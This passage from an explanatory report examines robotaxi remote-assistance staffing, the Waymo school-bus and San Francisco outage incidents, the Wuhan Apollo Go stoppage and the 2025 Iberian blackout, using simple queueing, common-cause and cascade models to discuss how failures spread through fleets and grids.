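| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140; 500 at worst | No |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 to the adviser, 80 back | No |
| Nuro | United States | 200 | No |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Not given | Yes, at up to 10 mph as a last resort |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | 150 from US centres, 250 from abroad | Only by prompting a stopped car forward at 2 mph |
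| Zoox | United States | 333 at worst | No |

Waymo was the only company to use advisers abroad, and those advisers hold Philippine driving licences instead of American ones. Markey's staff considered this a risk to safety and security. Waymo replied that it trains them on local road rules, and that a specialist team in the United States handles collisions and other complex events.

Waymo has said that about 70 advisers are on duty worldwide at any time. In February, when its fleet had just over 3,000 cars, that was one adviser for every 43 cars. The fleet has since grown to nearly 4,500, which would mean one adviser for every 64 cars if staffing had not changed.

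All seven companies said that their software rejects dangerous advice and stays in control, except that Tesla's staff can start driving a car remotely. They can do so only when the car is stopped or nearly stopped and every other remedy has failed, to avoid waiting for somebody to come and move it. Aurora (2026) wrote that if no adviser responds, its trucks must still reach safety, for instance by pulling off the freeway.

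Waymo's prompt is for a car stopped beside the shoulder of a fast road. The company had never used it outside training, so the first adviser to need it will be in the position Bainbridge described, performing a rare action where mistakes are dangerous.

Markey's staff cited research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote *driving* dangerous. No study or federal standard sets such a limit for advice. A delay that short matters much less when the car is stationary, because the adviser needs seconds to read the scene and answer. Delay matters more when the scene can change while the adviser is answering, as when a pedestrian steps into the suggested path. The companies rely on the car's own software to catch such changes.

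### How often people help

None of the companies would disclose how often advisers help. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and argued that the raw count would be misleading, since its cars resolve the vast majority of their questions before an adviser answers. If so, the company could publish the number of questions that advisers answer. Motional said that unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6% by 2026. If the number of other requests had stayed the same, the total would have dropped by almost 90%, but Motional did not give the total.

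Staffing limits how much help Waymo's cars can receive. Seventy advisers on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week. Waymo reported over 400,000 paid trips and 4 million miles a week, so even if the advisers never paused, they could give an average trip at most about 1 minute 46 seconds of attention. The true average must be lower, because they also check cars for cleanliness and need spare time for busy periods. People therefore cannot be secretly driving the cars, but these figures don't show whether one trip in fifty needs advice or one in two.

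Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Fortune that the technology "is not autonomous driving" but highly automated driving with people behind the scenes (Sataua (2026), *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). By the measures used for field robots, a car that needs ten seconds of advice an hour is highly autonomous, but nobody outside the companies can calculate how much advice the cars need. Senator Markey asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate and announced a bill that would set standards for the location, delay and qualifications of remote staff (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026)).

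### A wrong answer in Austin

In at least one case, software failed to reject dangerous advice, contrary to the claim that it would. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, published preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, approached a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road, with red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The car stopped, as the law requires, and was the first vehicle to do so. It then sent an adviser the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The adviser answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally. Nobody was hurt.

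Markey's staff asked whether the adviser lacked an American licence or was seeing an outdated picture. The NTSB says the adviser was in Novi, Michigan, and so was not one of Waymo's overseas staff. A delay of 150 milliseconds is also unlikely to explain the error, because the bus's arms were still out when the car passed. Investigators have not yet determined why the adviser gave the wrong answer.

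A car can reject bad advice only if it has evidence of its own. It can refuse a suggested path because its sensors detect a cyclist there, but it sent this question because its own evidence was inconclusive. The software could still have weighed the "No" against that evidence instead of treating it as a decision. In an invented example, the car is 90% sure that the bus is loading, and advisers answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. A "No" lowers the odds that the bus is loading from 9 to 1 to about 0.18 to 1, a probability of 16%. Waiting is still the better choice if passing a loading bus would be more than about five and a half times as harmful as a needless wait, which it plainly is when children are crossing.

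Remote staff have also helped after serious incidents. When a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, a remote adviser called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. In the 2023 Cruise crash, by contrast, the car pulled over by itself before anyone had checked what had happened.

### The San Francisco outage of December 2025

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation run by the utility PG&E cut off power to about a third of San Francisco. The outage began at 1:09 p.m. and peaked two hours later at about 130,000 customers, according to Smart Cities Dive (2025). Traffic lights went dark across the city.

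Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a junction where every driver must stop and take turns, as human drivers are also supposed to do. Waymo reports in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that they sometimes requested a "confirmation check" from an adviser first. Waymo had introduced these checks out of caution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time, so many requests came at once that a backlog formed, and cars stood in the road waiting for answers.

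Wang (2026) reports in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that Waymo's data show nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes each. Some accounts describe these as 1,500 stalled cars, but one car can stall more than once. SFCTA reports that Waymos delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on the way to two fires, including the substation fire itself.

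City dispatchers also called Waymo's hotline for emergency workers 31 times (KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*), and one of them waited on hold for 53 minutes, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Waymo eventually suspended its ride service and told its cars to park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. Rides resumed on Sunday.

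Waymo blamed the scale of the outage and took responsibility for the poor communication. Philip Koopman called the failure "entirely foreseeable", and told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault in the cars. Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, said the failure showed the need to regulate remote operation (Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025)).

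In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, law professor Bryant Walker Smith raised the possibility that Waymo managed its cars' requests for help badly once they exceeded its capacity. He had noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Advisers must free such cars in the right order, which is hard if the system treats each car as independent. Smith also questioned the cars' classification. A car that pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not is arguably Level 3, he wrote, because a Level 4 car must reach a safe state without help.

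A loss of cellular service could also have stalled the cars. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage knocked out cellular service, but Waymo attributed the delays to the number of requests for help. In January, Waymo declined to give the state's utilities commission a count of the stalled cars or a timeline (Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026)), and in March it declined to tell the city how long the cars had blocked traffic. Outsiders therefore cannot check which explanation accounts for most of the stops.

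### How the queue grows

Waymo cited 70 advisers in its letter, written two months after the outage. If each request takes 30 seconds, a figure invented for illustration, they can clear 140 requests a minute, and a backlog forms when requests arrive faster than that.

On an ordinary day, 50 requests arrive each minute and keep 25 advisers busy. The requests are independent, since a blocked driveway in Phoenix has nothing to do with a confusing traffic cone in Austin, so the number per minute varies little. More than 80 would arrive in a single minute only about once in three weeks, so 70 advisers look like more than enough.

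If a power cut raises the rate to 200 requests a minute, the backlog grows by 60 a minute. After ten minutes, 600 cars are waiting, and at 140 answers a minute the next car to join the queue will wait over four minutes. That is about a thousand times the quarter-second delay that worried Markey's staff. The backlog's growth slows only when so many cars have stopped that few are left to send new requests.

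If a company hires enough staff only for independent requests, they will be overwhelmed when one event causes all the requests at once. Doubling the staff to 140 would be enough for 200 requests a minute but not for 400, and larger fleets produce larger surges. The company can't see this risk in its average load, which can stay low for years.

The published figures suggest that the number of requests does not fully explain what happened in San Francisco. Even if each of the 7,000 crossings had led to a 30-second request, 70 advisers could have cleared them all in 50 minutes. Spread evenly over four hours, the requests would have arrived at 29 a minute, which would overload 70 advisers only if each request took more than 2.4 minutes. The requests may have been tightly bunched or taken much longer than usual, or cars blocked by other cars may have kept sending more. Too few advisers may also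 have been on duty or certified for the task. Several of these explanations fit Smith's suspicion about how Waymo managed its queue.

Answering urgent requests first would help even without more staff. Suppose 20 of the 200 requests each minute come from cars blocking a junction. If those go first, ten advisers can answer them immediately. The backlog still grows by 60 requests a minute, but they come from cars that aren't blocking a junction. Waymo told the city in March that it had introduced a form of triage.

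### Fewer requests

The most direct remedy is for cars to send fewer requests for help. Waymo says its cars now receive information about regional outages and can more decisively cross junctions where the traffic lights are out.

Engineers tend to eliminate the easy requests first, so the work falls by less than the number of requests. Suppose that nine requests in ten take 20 seconds and the tenth takes two minutes, an average of 30 seconds. Eliminating all the easy ones cuts the number of requests by 90% but the work by only 60%. A surge that would have brought 200 requests a minute then occupies 40 advisers instead of 100. But those advisers handle only hard cases and lose the routine practice that taught them what a normal junction looks like, which is another example of Bainbridge's irony.

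Cars that do not ask for help also lose the protection of an adviser's check. To take an invented figure, if advisers would have prevented one bad crossing in 2,000, dropping the checks would have let through three or four over 7,000 crossings. Whether dropping them is worthwhile depends on how often advisers are wrong and how much harm a stalled car does, such as by holding up an ambulance at a junction for four minutes.

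### Group instructions

A single instruction can also handle an event that affects many cars. Waymo's director of product management, Chinmay Jain, told the March hearing that the company can now send an instruction to the whole fleet during a regional outage, so that cars at dark traffic lights "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", Wang reports. Remote staff's workload then no longer depends on the number of cars, so requests don't queue.

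A group instruction has to suit every car that receives it. During the outage, police directed traffic by hand at some junctions, where the rule about taking turns did not apply. Waymo's recall in November 2026 concerned cars that did not stay stopped at such junctions. A mistaken group instruction is a common-cause failure that moves hundreds of cars, compared with one car for a mistaken "No" about a school bus.

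A group instruction also covers only the event it was written for. An instruction about dark traffic signals did not help on 4 July 2026, when crowds and traffic trapped dozens of Waymos after the fireworks. Staff can write a new instruction during an event, but they first have to recognise that many requests have the same cause. Software could alert them when, say, 50 cars in one district send the same question within five minutes.

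### Authority to act on the spot

Remote helpers can't be reached if the phone network fails, so a person or machine at the scene must be able to act alone. On a power grid, protective relays disconnect a faulty line without instructions from the control room. Similarly, a car that received no answer within a minute could follow its own rule and take its turn at the junction, or find a place to park. In the queue example, no car would then wait longer than a minute, but 60 cars a minute would get no advice.

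Waymo says that its cars can find a place to pull over if they lose contact with advisers. In San Francisco, advisers were apparently still reachable but slow, so a rule about lost contact may not have applied. A time limit on waiting for advice covers both cases, but it works only where the car can acceptably act without that advice. The car could do so at a dark signal but not in front of the school bus, where the safe default is to keep waiting.

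Zoox monitors how busy its advisers are and, when they are overloaded, can put fewer robotaxis into service to reduce requests for help. This is useful if the company does it before cars get stuck, because a stranded car cannot leave service.

People at the scene can move a car when neither its software nor an adviser can. Waymo told KQED that its roadside staff or tow trucks did almost all of this work during the outage, but that emergency workers moved two cars. City officials object to becoming "default roadside assistance". They wanted Waymo to feed their "avoid the area" notices directly into the cars, but the company would not commit to that at the hearing. A 2024 California law requires that, from July 2026, emergency workers be able to reach a human operator within 30 seconds. On the night of the outage, the dispatcher waited more than 100 times that long for an answer.

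California's legislature went further in 2026 with SB 1246, which it sent to the governor. The bill would require remote *drivers* to work in the United States and hold an American licence, according to the Office of Senator Dave Cortese's *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*. An early version also required one remote assistant or driver for every three vehicles, and technicians who could reach an incident within 10 minutes. That ratio would have meant about 1,000 people on duty for Waymo's February fleet instead of 70. The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected that a fixed ratio ignores how often cars need help. The criticism is fair, but regulators cannot write a better rule while the companies keep that frequency secret.

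People also have to feel free to use the authority they are given. Grid operators are allowed to cut off some customers to keep the power on for the rest, but they can hesitate because those customers will certainly complain and the blackout may never come. The task force on the 2003 blackout therefore recommended protecting operators from liability and retaliation if they cut off customers under approved guidelines. A robotaxi supervisor who can park a whole fleet faces the same choice, because parking it will certainly lose fares and the traffic jam it is meant to prevent may never form.

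## Failures that spread through fleets and networks

Staffing and backup plans that assume machines fail independently are inadequate when one event stops hundreds of them. Failures can be linked in two ways. In a *common-cause failure*, one cause disables several units or safeguards at once, as when a cloud server outage stops a whole fleet. In a *cascading failure*, one component's failure causes others to fail in turn, as when a power line disconnects and overloads its neighbours.

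### The beta-factor model

Suppose a robot has two brakes that each fail once in 1,000 demands, or both together once in a million if the failures are unrelated. Nuclear engineers in the 1970s introduced a simple correction for the case where they are related. They call the share of a safeguard's failures that also disables the other one β, and write q for the failure rate of each:

P(both fail) = βq + ((1 − β)q)²

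With q at 0.001 and β at 5%, the first term is 50 in a million and the second is 0.9 in a million, so the brakes fail together about 51 times in a million demands. Because of the small shared cause, that is about 51 times the rate found by multiplying the two brakes' failure probabilities.

| Design | Joint failures per million demands |
|---|---|
| Two brakes, no shared causes | 1 |
| Two brakes, β = 5% | 51 |
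| Three brakes, β = 5% | 50 |
| Two brakes, β = 1% | 11 |

The third brake achieves almost nothing, because the shared cause disables it too. Money spent on removing shared causes does far more.

Engineers can estimate β, the fraction of failures that disable both units, from maintenance logs without waiting for many double failures. If one brake has failed 60 times and the other worked every time, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that β is below 5%. The estimate covers only the causes that were present while the log was running, so a log from a robot that has never driven on ice can't be used to estimate how often ice disables both brakes.

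Autonomous machines share more than brakes:

- **Software.** All of Waymo's cars run the same program, so the flaw behind its June recall was in 3,871 cars.
- **Maps.** A kerb drawn in the wrong place misleads every car that loads the map.
- **Clocks.** If a car's clock runs 0.1 seconds slow, the lidar and the radar both misplace an oncoming car by 1.5 metres at 15 metres per second. The two sensors agree, so a cross-check finds nothing.
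- **Suppliers.** One manufacturer's default settings can end up in thousands of inverters, as they did before the Blue Cut fire.
- **Weather.** Heavy rain flooded streets around San Francisco on 18 November 2026. Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, but one car still blocked a flooded junction and another broke down, and the company paused its Bay Area service at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026).
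- **Networks.** Cars that rely on a distant server can all lose it in the same second.

### A fleet stops in Wuhan

The last of these probably stopped at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go driverless taxis in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026. The figure of 100 comes from a traffic police officer quoted by Reuters (2026). Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. that the cars were blocking roads, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Some had stopped in fast lanes or in the middle of elevated expressways with their hazard lights flashing (TechNode, *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays*, 2026). Police reported no injuries, though Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, mentions videos of stalled cars that other drivers had hit from behind.

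Passengers had trouble getting help. 凤凰网科技 reported that the system hung up each time one passenger pressed the emergency button, and that customer service answered only after more than 20 calls. Another passenger waited on an elevated road for almost two hours until traffic police came.

In their first statements, the police blamed a "system failure" without elaborating, and Baidu had not explained the cause by 2 April. The fullest explanation is in a July commentary on 凤凰网科技. According to it, the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered their fallback of stopping where they were. This fits what witnesses saw, but it is a press account and not a published investigation.

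If that account is right, every car behaved as designed. Stopping in the lane is defensible when one car loses its connection on a quiet street. It is dangerous on an expressway, and when 100 cars do it at once, they block the crews who come to move them. The city was working normally, unlike in the San Francisco outage, and the fault was in the service itself.

Baidu suspended the service across the city the next day. China also stopped granting robotaxi permits for several months, until July (San Vicente, 2026, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*). Apollo Go was back in three Wuhan districts by 3 August.

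The usual reliability measures would hardly reflect an evening when many cars stall together. A fleet in which 100 cars each stall once a month, at different times, has the same mean time between failures as one in which all 100 stall together on one evening a month, yet the first fleet would barely disrupt a city. Operators therefore also need to track the largest number of machines that have failed at the same time.

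### How cascades grow

In a cascade the failures arrive one after another. A simple *branching model* describes them by one number, r, the average number of further failures that each failure triggers. The first failure triggers r others, those trigger r² between them, and so on:

expected total = 1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − r), for r below 1

If each failure causes r further failures on average, a single initial failure leads to an expected total of 2 failures at r = 0.5, 10 at r = 0.9 and 100 at r = 0.99. When r is 1 or more, the expected total has no limit, and a cascade can continue until everything has failed.

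Cascade sizes vary widely around the average. If each failure triggers a random number of further failures with mean r = 0.99 (engineers usually assume a Poisson distribution), just over half of cascades end after one or two failures, but about one in 60 reaches 1,000 or more. After fifty small incidents, an operator could easily overestimate how well the system contains failures.

The value of r can also change with a system's load. In the earlier example of three lines with limits of 400 megawatts each, the loss of one line triggers no others when they carry 800 megawatts in total. At 810 megawatts, the same loss puts 405 on each of the remaining lines, and both may disconnect. An increase of about 1% in the load can therefore raise r from 0 to as much as 2.

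### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

A cascading failure cut power to more than 50 million people in Spain and Portugal in less than 90 seconds. A panel of 49 experts from European grid operators and regulators investigated the blackout under ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, and published its final report in March 2026.

Voltage drove the cascade. Alternating-current grids control voltage through *reactive power*, which surges back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing any net work. Lightly loaded high-voltage lines supply reactive power, which raises the voltage. To hold the voltage down, reactive power must be absorbed by generators or by *shunt reactors*, which are large coils that operators connect to the grid for this purpose.

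ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), the panel's own briefing, and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026), a long summary of the 472 pages, give the sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From about 9:00 | Voltage in Spain becomes more variable. |
| 12:03–12:08 | Power on the Iberian grid swings back and forth 0.63 times a second. The panel traced this to unstable converters, the power electronics of plants in one area of southern Spain. |
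| 12:19–12:22 | A slower swing, 0.2 times a second, runs between large areas of the European grid. |
| Before 12:32 | Spanish and French operators have damped the swings by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, which raises the voltage. It is still below 420 kilovolts. |
| From 12:32:00 | Voltage climbs. Large wind and solar plants cut output by about 500 megawatts, and smaller ones by 208. |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects on high voltage, taking 355 megawatts with it. |
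| 12:33:16 | Two substations near Badajoz lose 727 megawatts of solar power. |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Another 928 megawatts of wind and solar disconnect in five provinces. |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe. |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect. |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France, a direct-current line, goes. The grid collapses. |

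The loss near Granada was 355 megawatts, well within the N−1 rule, which covers the loss of a Spanish nuclear reactor producing about 1,000 megawatts. But plants that disconnect also stop absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose past the limits of other plants and they disconnected too. The next two big losses were 727 and 928 megawatts. Treating the three losses as generations of a cascade, which is crude, gives an r (the ratio of each loss to the one before) of about 2 and then 1.3.

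### Why nothing stopped it

Most Spanish wind and solar plants made the swings worse because their operating rules required them to absorb reactive power in a fixed ratio to the power they produced, whatever the voltage was. For example, if they absorbed 20 units for every 100 megawatts produced, the 500-megawatt cut at 12:32 would have removed 100 units of absorption just as the grid needed more.

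Conventional power stations were supposed to provide the active control, but the panel found that several large ones met the required level of reactive power less than 75% of the time. The rules did not specify how fast the stations had to respond, and the stations paid no penalty for falling short. Operators also had no live display of the gap between the reactive power they needed and what the plants supplied, according to pv magazine.

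Shunt reactors could have helped, but operators had to switch them by hand. They had disconnected some of them minutes earlier, when the swings briefly pulled the voltage down. At 12:32 only about 58% of the capacity was in use, and operators had no time to connect the rest.

The voltage margin was also thin. Most of Europe keeps its highest-voltage grid between 380 and 420 kilovolts. Spain allowed up to 435, while plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440, depending on their age, so the gap was 5 kilovolts at best. Some plants had set their protection below the required limits, and some disconnected instantly instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass. Data from two inverter manufacturers also showed that rooftop solar systems, which grid operators could neither see nor control, switched off as the voltage rose.

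Automatic systems in both countries then cut off customers as a last defence. They worked as designed but did not help, because they were meant for a different failure, a shortage of generation, which makes the frequency fall. Cutting off customers restores the balance between generation and demand, but it also reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage.

The blackout led to an argument over solar power, and the panel's simulations suggest that how plants controlled voltage mattered more than the share of power that came from solar. Larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, but more *inertia*, the momentum of heavy spinning generators that slows changes in frequency, would not have kept Iberia synchronized with the European grid. Spinning generators can also control voltage, however, so the simulations don't refute the complaint that too few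 of them were running.

### Getting the power back

Portugal's grid was fully restored at 12:22 a.m. the next day and Spain's at about 4:00 a.m. Engineers began restoring power by importing electricity from France and Morocco and by *black starts*, in which a power station starts without outside electricity and supplies a small island of customers. Several black starts failed, including those in Galicia, Toledo and Andalusia, and those regions had to wait for power from their neighbours. Uncontrolled solar output made some islands unstable. Telephone systems failed at local grid companies and power stations, but the national operators' systems kept working.

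Spain's regulator, the CNMC, later warned that nobody had ever fully tested the restoration process (González, 2026, *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*). As with any rarely used safeguard, faults in recovery equipment that sits unused for decades stay hidden until people need the equipment.

### What the panel recommended

| Weakness | Recommendation |
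|---|---|
| Wind and solar plants ignored the voltage | Have them adjust reactive power to the voltage wherever possible |
| People switched reactors by hand | Switch them automatically |
| Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts | Keep to the European range of 380 to 420 |
| Plants disconnected too early | Check their protection settings, and investigate every unexpected disconnection in normal operation |
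| Rooftop solar switched off unseen | Require small systems to ride through brief high voltage |
| Defence plans reacted only to frequency | Make them respond to fast voltage changes and swings |
| Black starts and telephones failed | Test black starts every three years, and give operators 24 hours of communications that don't depend on public networks |

Investigating ordinary disconnections may be the most useful of these over the long run. If a plant trips at too low a voltage on a quiet day, engineers can find the problem before it does harm.

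The recommendations are voluntary, and the panel has no mandate to check whether anyone follows them. The root causes resembled those of a 2024 disturbance in south-eastern Europe, and the panel amended two recommendations from that investigation. Balkan Green Energy News reported in April 2026 that ENTSO-E had since attributed a blackout in North Macedonia to high voltage as well, so the problem is not limited to Spain.

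### The dispute over blame

The panel named no single cause and assigned no liability. Red Eléctrica (2025), which operates the grid, concluded in June 2025 that one group of plants had wrongly disconnected and another had broken the voltage-control rules. It said its planning for the day had assumed, as usual, that every plant would comply. The big utilities blame that planning. According to Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026), their association's president said the operator had run the grid that day with the year's lowest level of synchronous generation (from spinning generators) and had left a known weakness in voltage control uncorrected despite repeated alerts. The Sun Malaysia's *Iberian blackout first known caused by excessive voltage, report says* notes that the utilities also objected to Red Eléctrica's representatives sitting on the panel.

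These accounts are compatible. Plants fell short of what the rules required, and the operator's plan worked only if they complied. The two sides disagree about whether an operator may plan on full compliance when it can't observe compliance as it happens. That may be a question of law for a court, but the engineering answer is no, because a plan that assumes every safeguard will work has no margin if one fails.

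In April 2026 the regulator opened cases against the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, and over plants belonging to Endesa, Naturgy, Iberdrola and Repsol, according to Ara's *Competition points to Red Eléctrica for its role during the blackout* (2026). By December it had worked out its first proposed fines, for minor infringements that carry a maximum of €600,000 (Qué!, *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón*, 2026). Three cases were classed as "very serious", including those against Iberdrola and Red Eléctrica's parent company (El Español, *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón*, 2026). The regulator expected to close about fifty cases in March 2027 and leave Red Eléctrica's until last (Qué!, *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico*, 2026).

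In November the oil company Repsol sued Red Eléctrica and the distribution companies of three utilities for €120 million over damage to five industrial sites (Euronews, *Repsol sues Spanish power firms for €120m over 2025 blackout*, 2026). The claim is 200 times the maximum fine for a minor infringement. If the panel is right that plants neglected voltage control partly because doing so cost them nothing, the size of the eventual penalties will matter more than who gets the most blame in the press.

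### When somebody wants the failure

All the probabilities so far describe accidents, whose timing does not depend on how much damage they would do. Suppose that for one hour a week a grid has too little reserve to survive a particular loss. An accident that causes this loss has a 1 in 168 chance of falling in that hour, but an attacker who can recognise the hour can wait for it.

An attacker also looks for whatever the safeguards have in common. Two brakes that fail together by accident 51 times in a million may fail together every time for an attacker who has found a weakness in both. A long clean record doesn't help much either. Waymo's 271 million miles are good evidence about cyclists and red lights, but almost no evidence about attacks that nobody has yet tried. Unlike hazards such as flooded roads, attackers also move on to the next weakness after engineers fix the software.

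Poland had a serious attack of this kind on 29 December 2025. According to CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, attackers hit more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a heat and power plant that supplies almost half a million customers, during snowstorms and low temperatures. The grid companies lost communication with the farms, and the attackers damaged some of the control equipment there, but the farms kept generating and no customers lost electricity or heat.

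The outcome that day was reassuring, but the method of attack is less so. Each site was small, and losing the ability to monitor one would have been a nuisance, but the attackers reached more than thirty in a day. The grid companies could then neither monitor nor adjust the plants, a condition the Iberian panel listed as a hazard in the case of rooftop solar.

In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in several walking robots from the Chinese maker Unitree that would let one compromised robot take over others within radio range. The branching model applies to such an attack. If each compromised robot took over three others before its owner noticed, r would be 3. Owners would have to repair more than two-thirds of the robots to bring r below 1, after which an outbreak would die out by itself.

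### Limiting the spread

**Diverse designs** reduce β itself. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 cars runs one program, which has a 1% chance each year of a fault that stops every car. If the operator instead runs two unrelated programs on 500 cars each, and each program has the same 1% chance of a fault, the expected number of stopped cars is still 10 a year. But the chance of losing the whole fleet at once falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. Diversity is worth having when 1,000 stranded cars do more than twice the harm of 500, which is likely in a city with few tow trucks.

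Splitting a fleet between two independently written programs takes more than a second programming team. Each program gathers only half the miles, so its makers need twice as long to show that it is safe. Separate teams also make similar mistakes. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of one program written independently from the same specification, and the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain.

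Varied protection settings can let a failure spread. Suppose ten power plants have voltage limits of 430, 431 and so on up to 439 kilovolts, and each raises the grid's voltage by 1 kilovolt when it disconnects. A rise to 430 disconnects the first plant, which raises the voltage to 431 and disconnects the second, until all ten have disconnected. If every limit were 440, no plant would disconnect at 430. Protection settings should all be high enough to tolerate such a rise, while equipment and software should vary.

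**Staged updates** send new software to a few machines first. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers all at once and disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers. If Waymo gave a new version to 45 of its 4,488 cars for a day, at 20 hours of driving each, a flaw that appears once in 1,000 hours would have a 59% chance of showing up. After a week the chance would be over 99%. The trial would probably miss a flaw that appears only during a flood or a traffic break. When an update repairs a dangerous fault, staging it also leaves the other machines with that fault for longer.

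**Isolation** lowers r by cutting the paths along which failures travel. When the lines to France disconnected, the collapse hardly affected the rest of Europe, but Iberia lost its outside support. No plant in Portugal disconnected before 12:33:18, and its conventional plants had controlled voltage as they should, according to Spain's energy minister. Portugal still lost power because its grid was connected to Spain's. Isolation helps the disconnected region only if it can run by itself, and the failed black starts suggest that this is hard to arrange quickly.

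A robotaxi company can isolate faults more cheaply by running separate servers for separate groups of cars. A server fault then strands only one group, and the crews have a chance of clearing those cars.

**Local operation** helps fleets the most because network outages are common. A cloud service that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. The Polish farms kept generating because production didn't depend on the link the attackers cut. A draft mandatory standard in China, which may or may not be a response to Wuhan, would require an automated car to rely on its own systems when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails. The draft was completed on 16 June 2026, according to the July commentary on 凤凰网科技.

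A car without a network connection can't receive updates about road closures, so it shouldn't keep taking passengers all day on an old map. It can finish its trip or find a parking place, since a map that was current ten minutes ago is rarely wrong. But if a thousand cars look for kerb space at once, they can jam the streets they are trying to clear, and if they all reconnect at once, they can overload a server that has just recovered. A random delay of a few minutes before each car reconnects would spread the load. Power engineers face the same problem when rooftop solar reconnects after a blackout, and the Iberian panel asked for clear rules on when it may do so.
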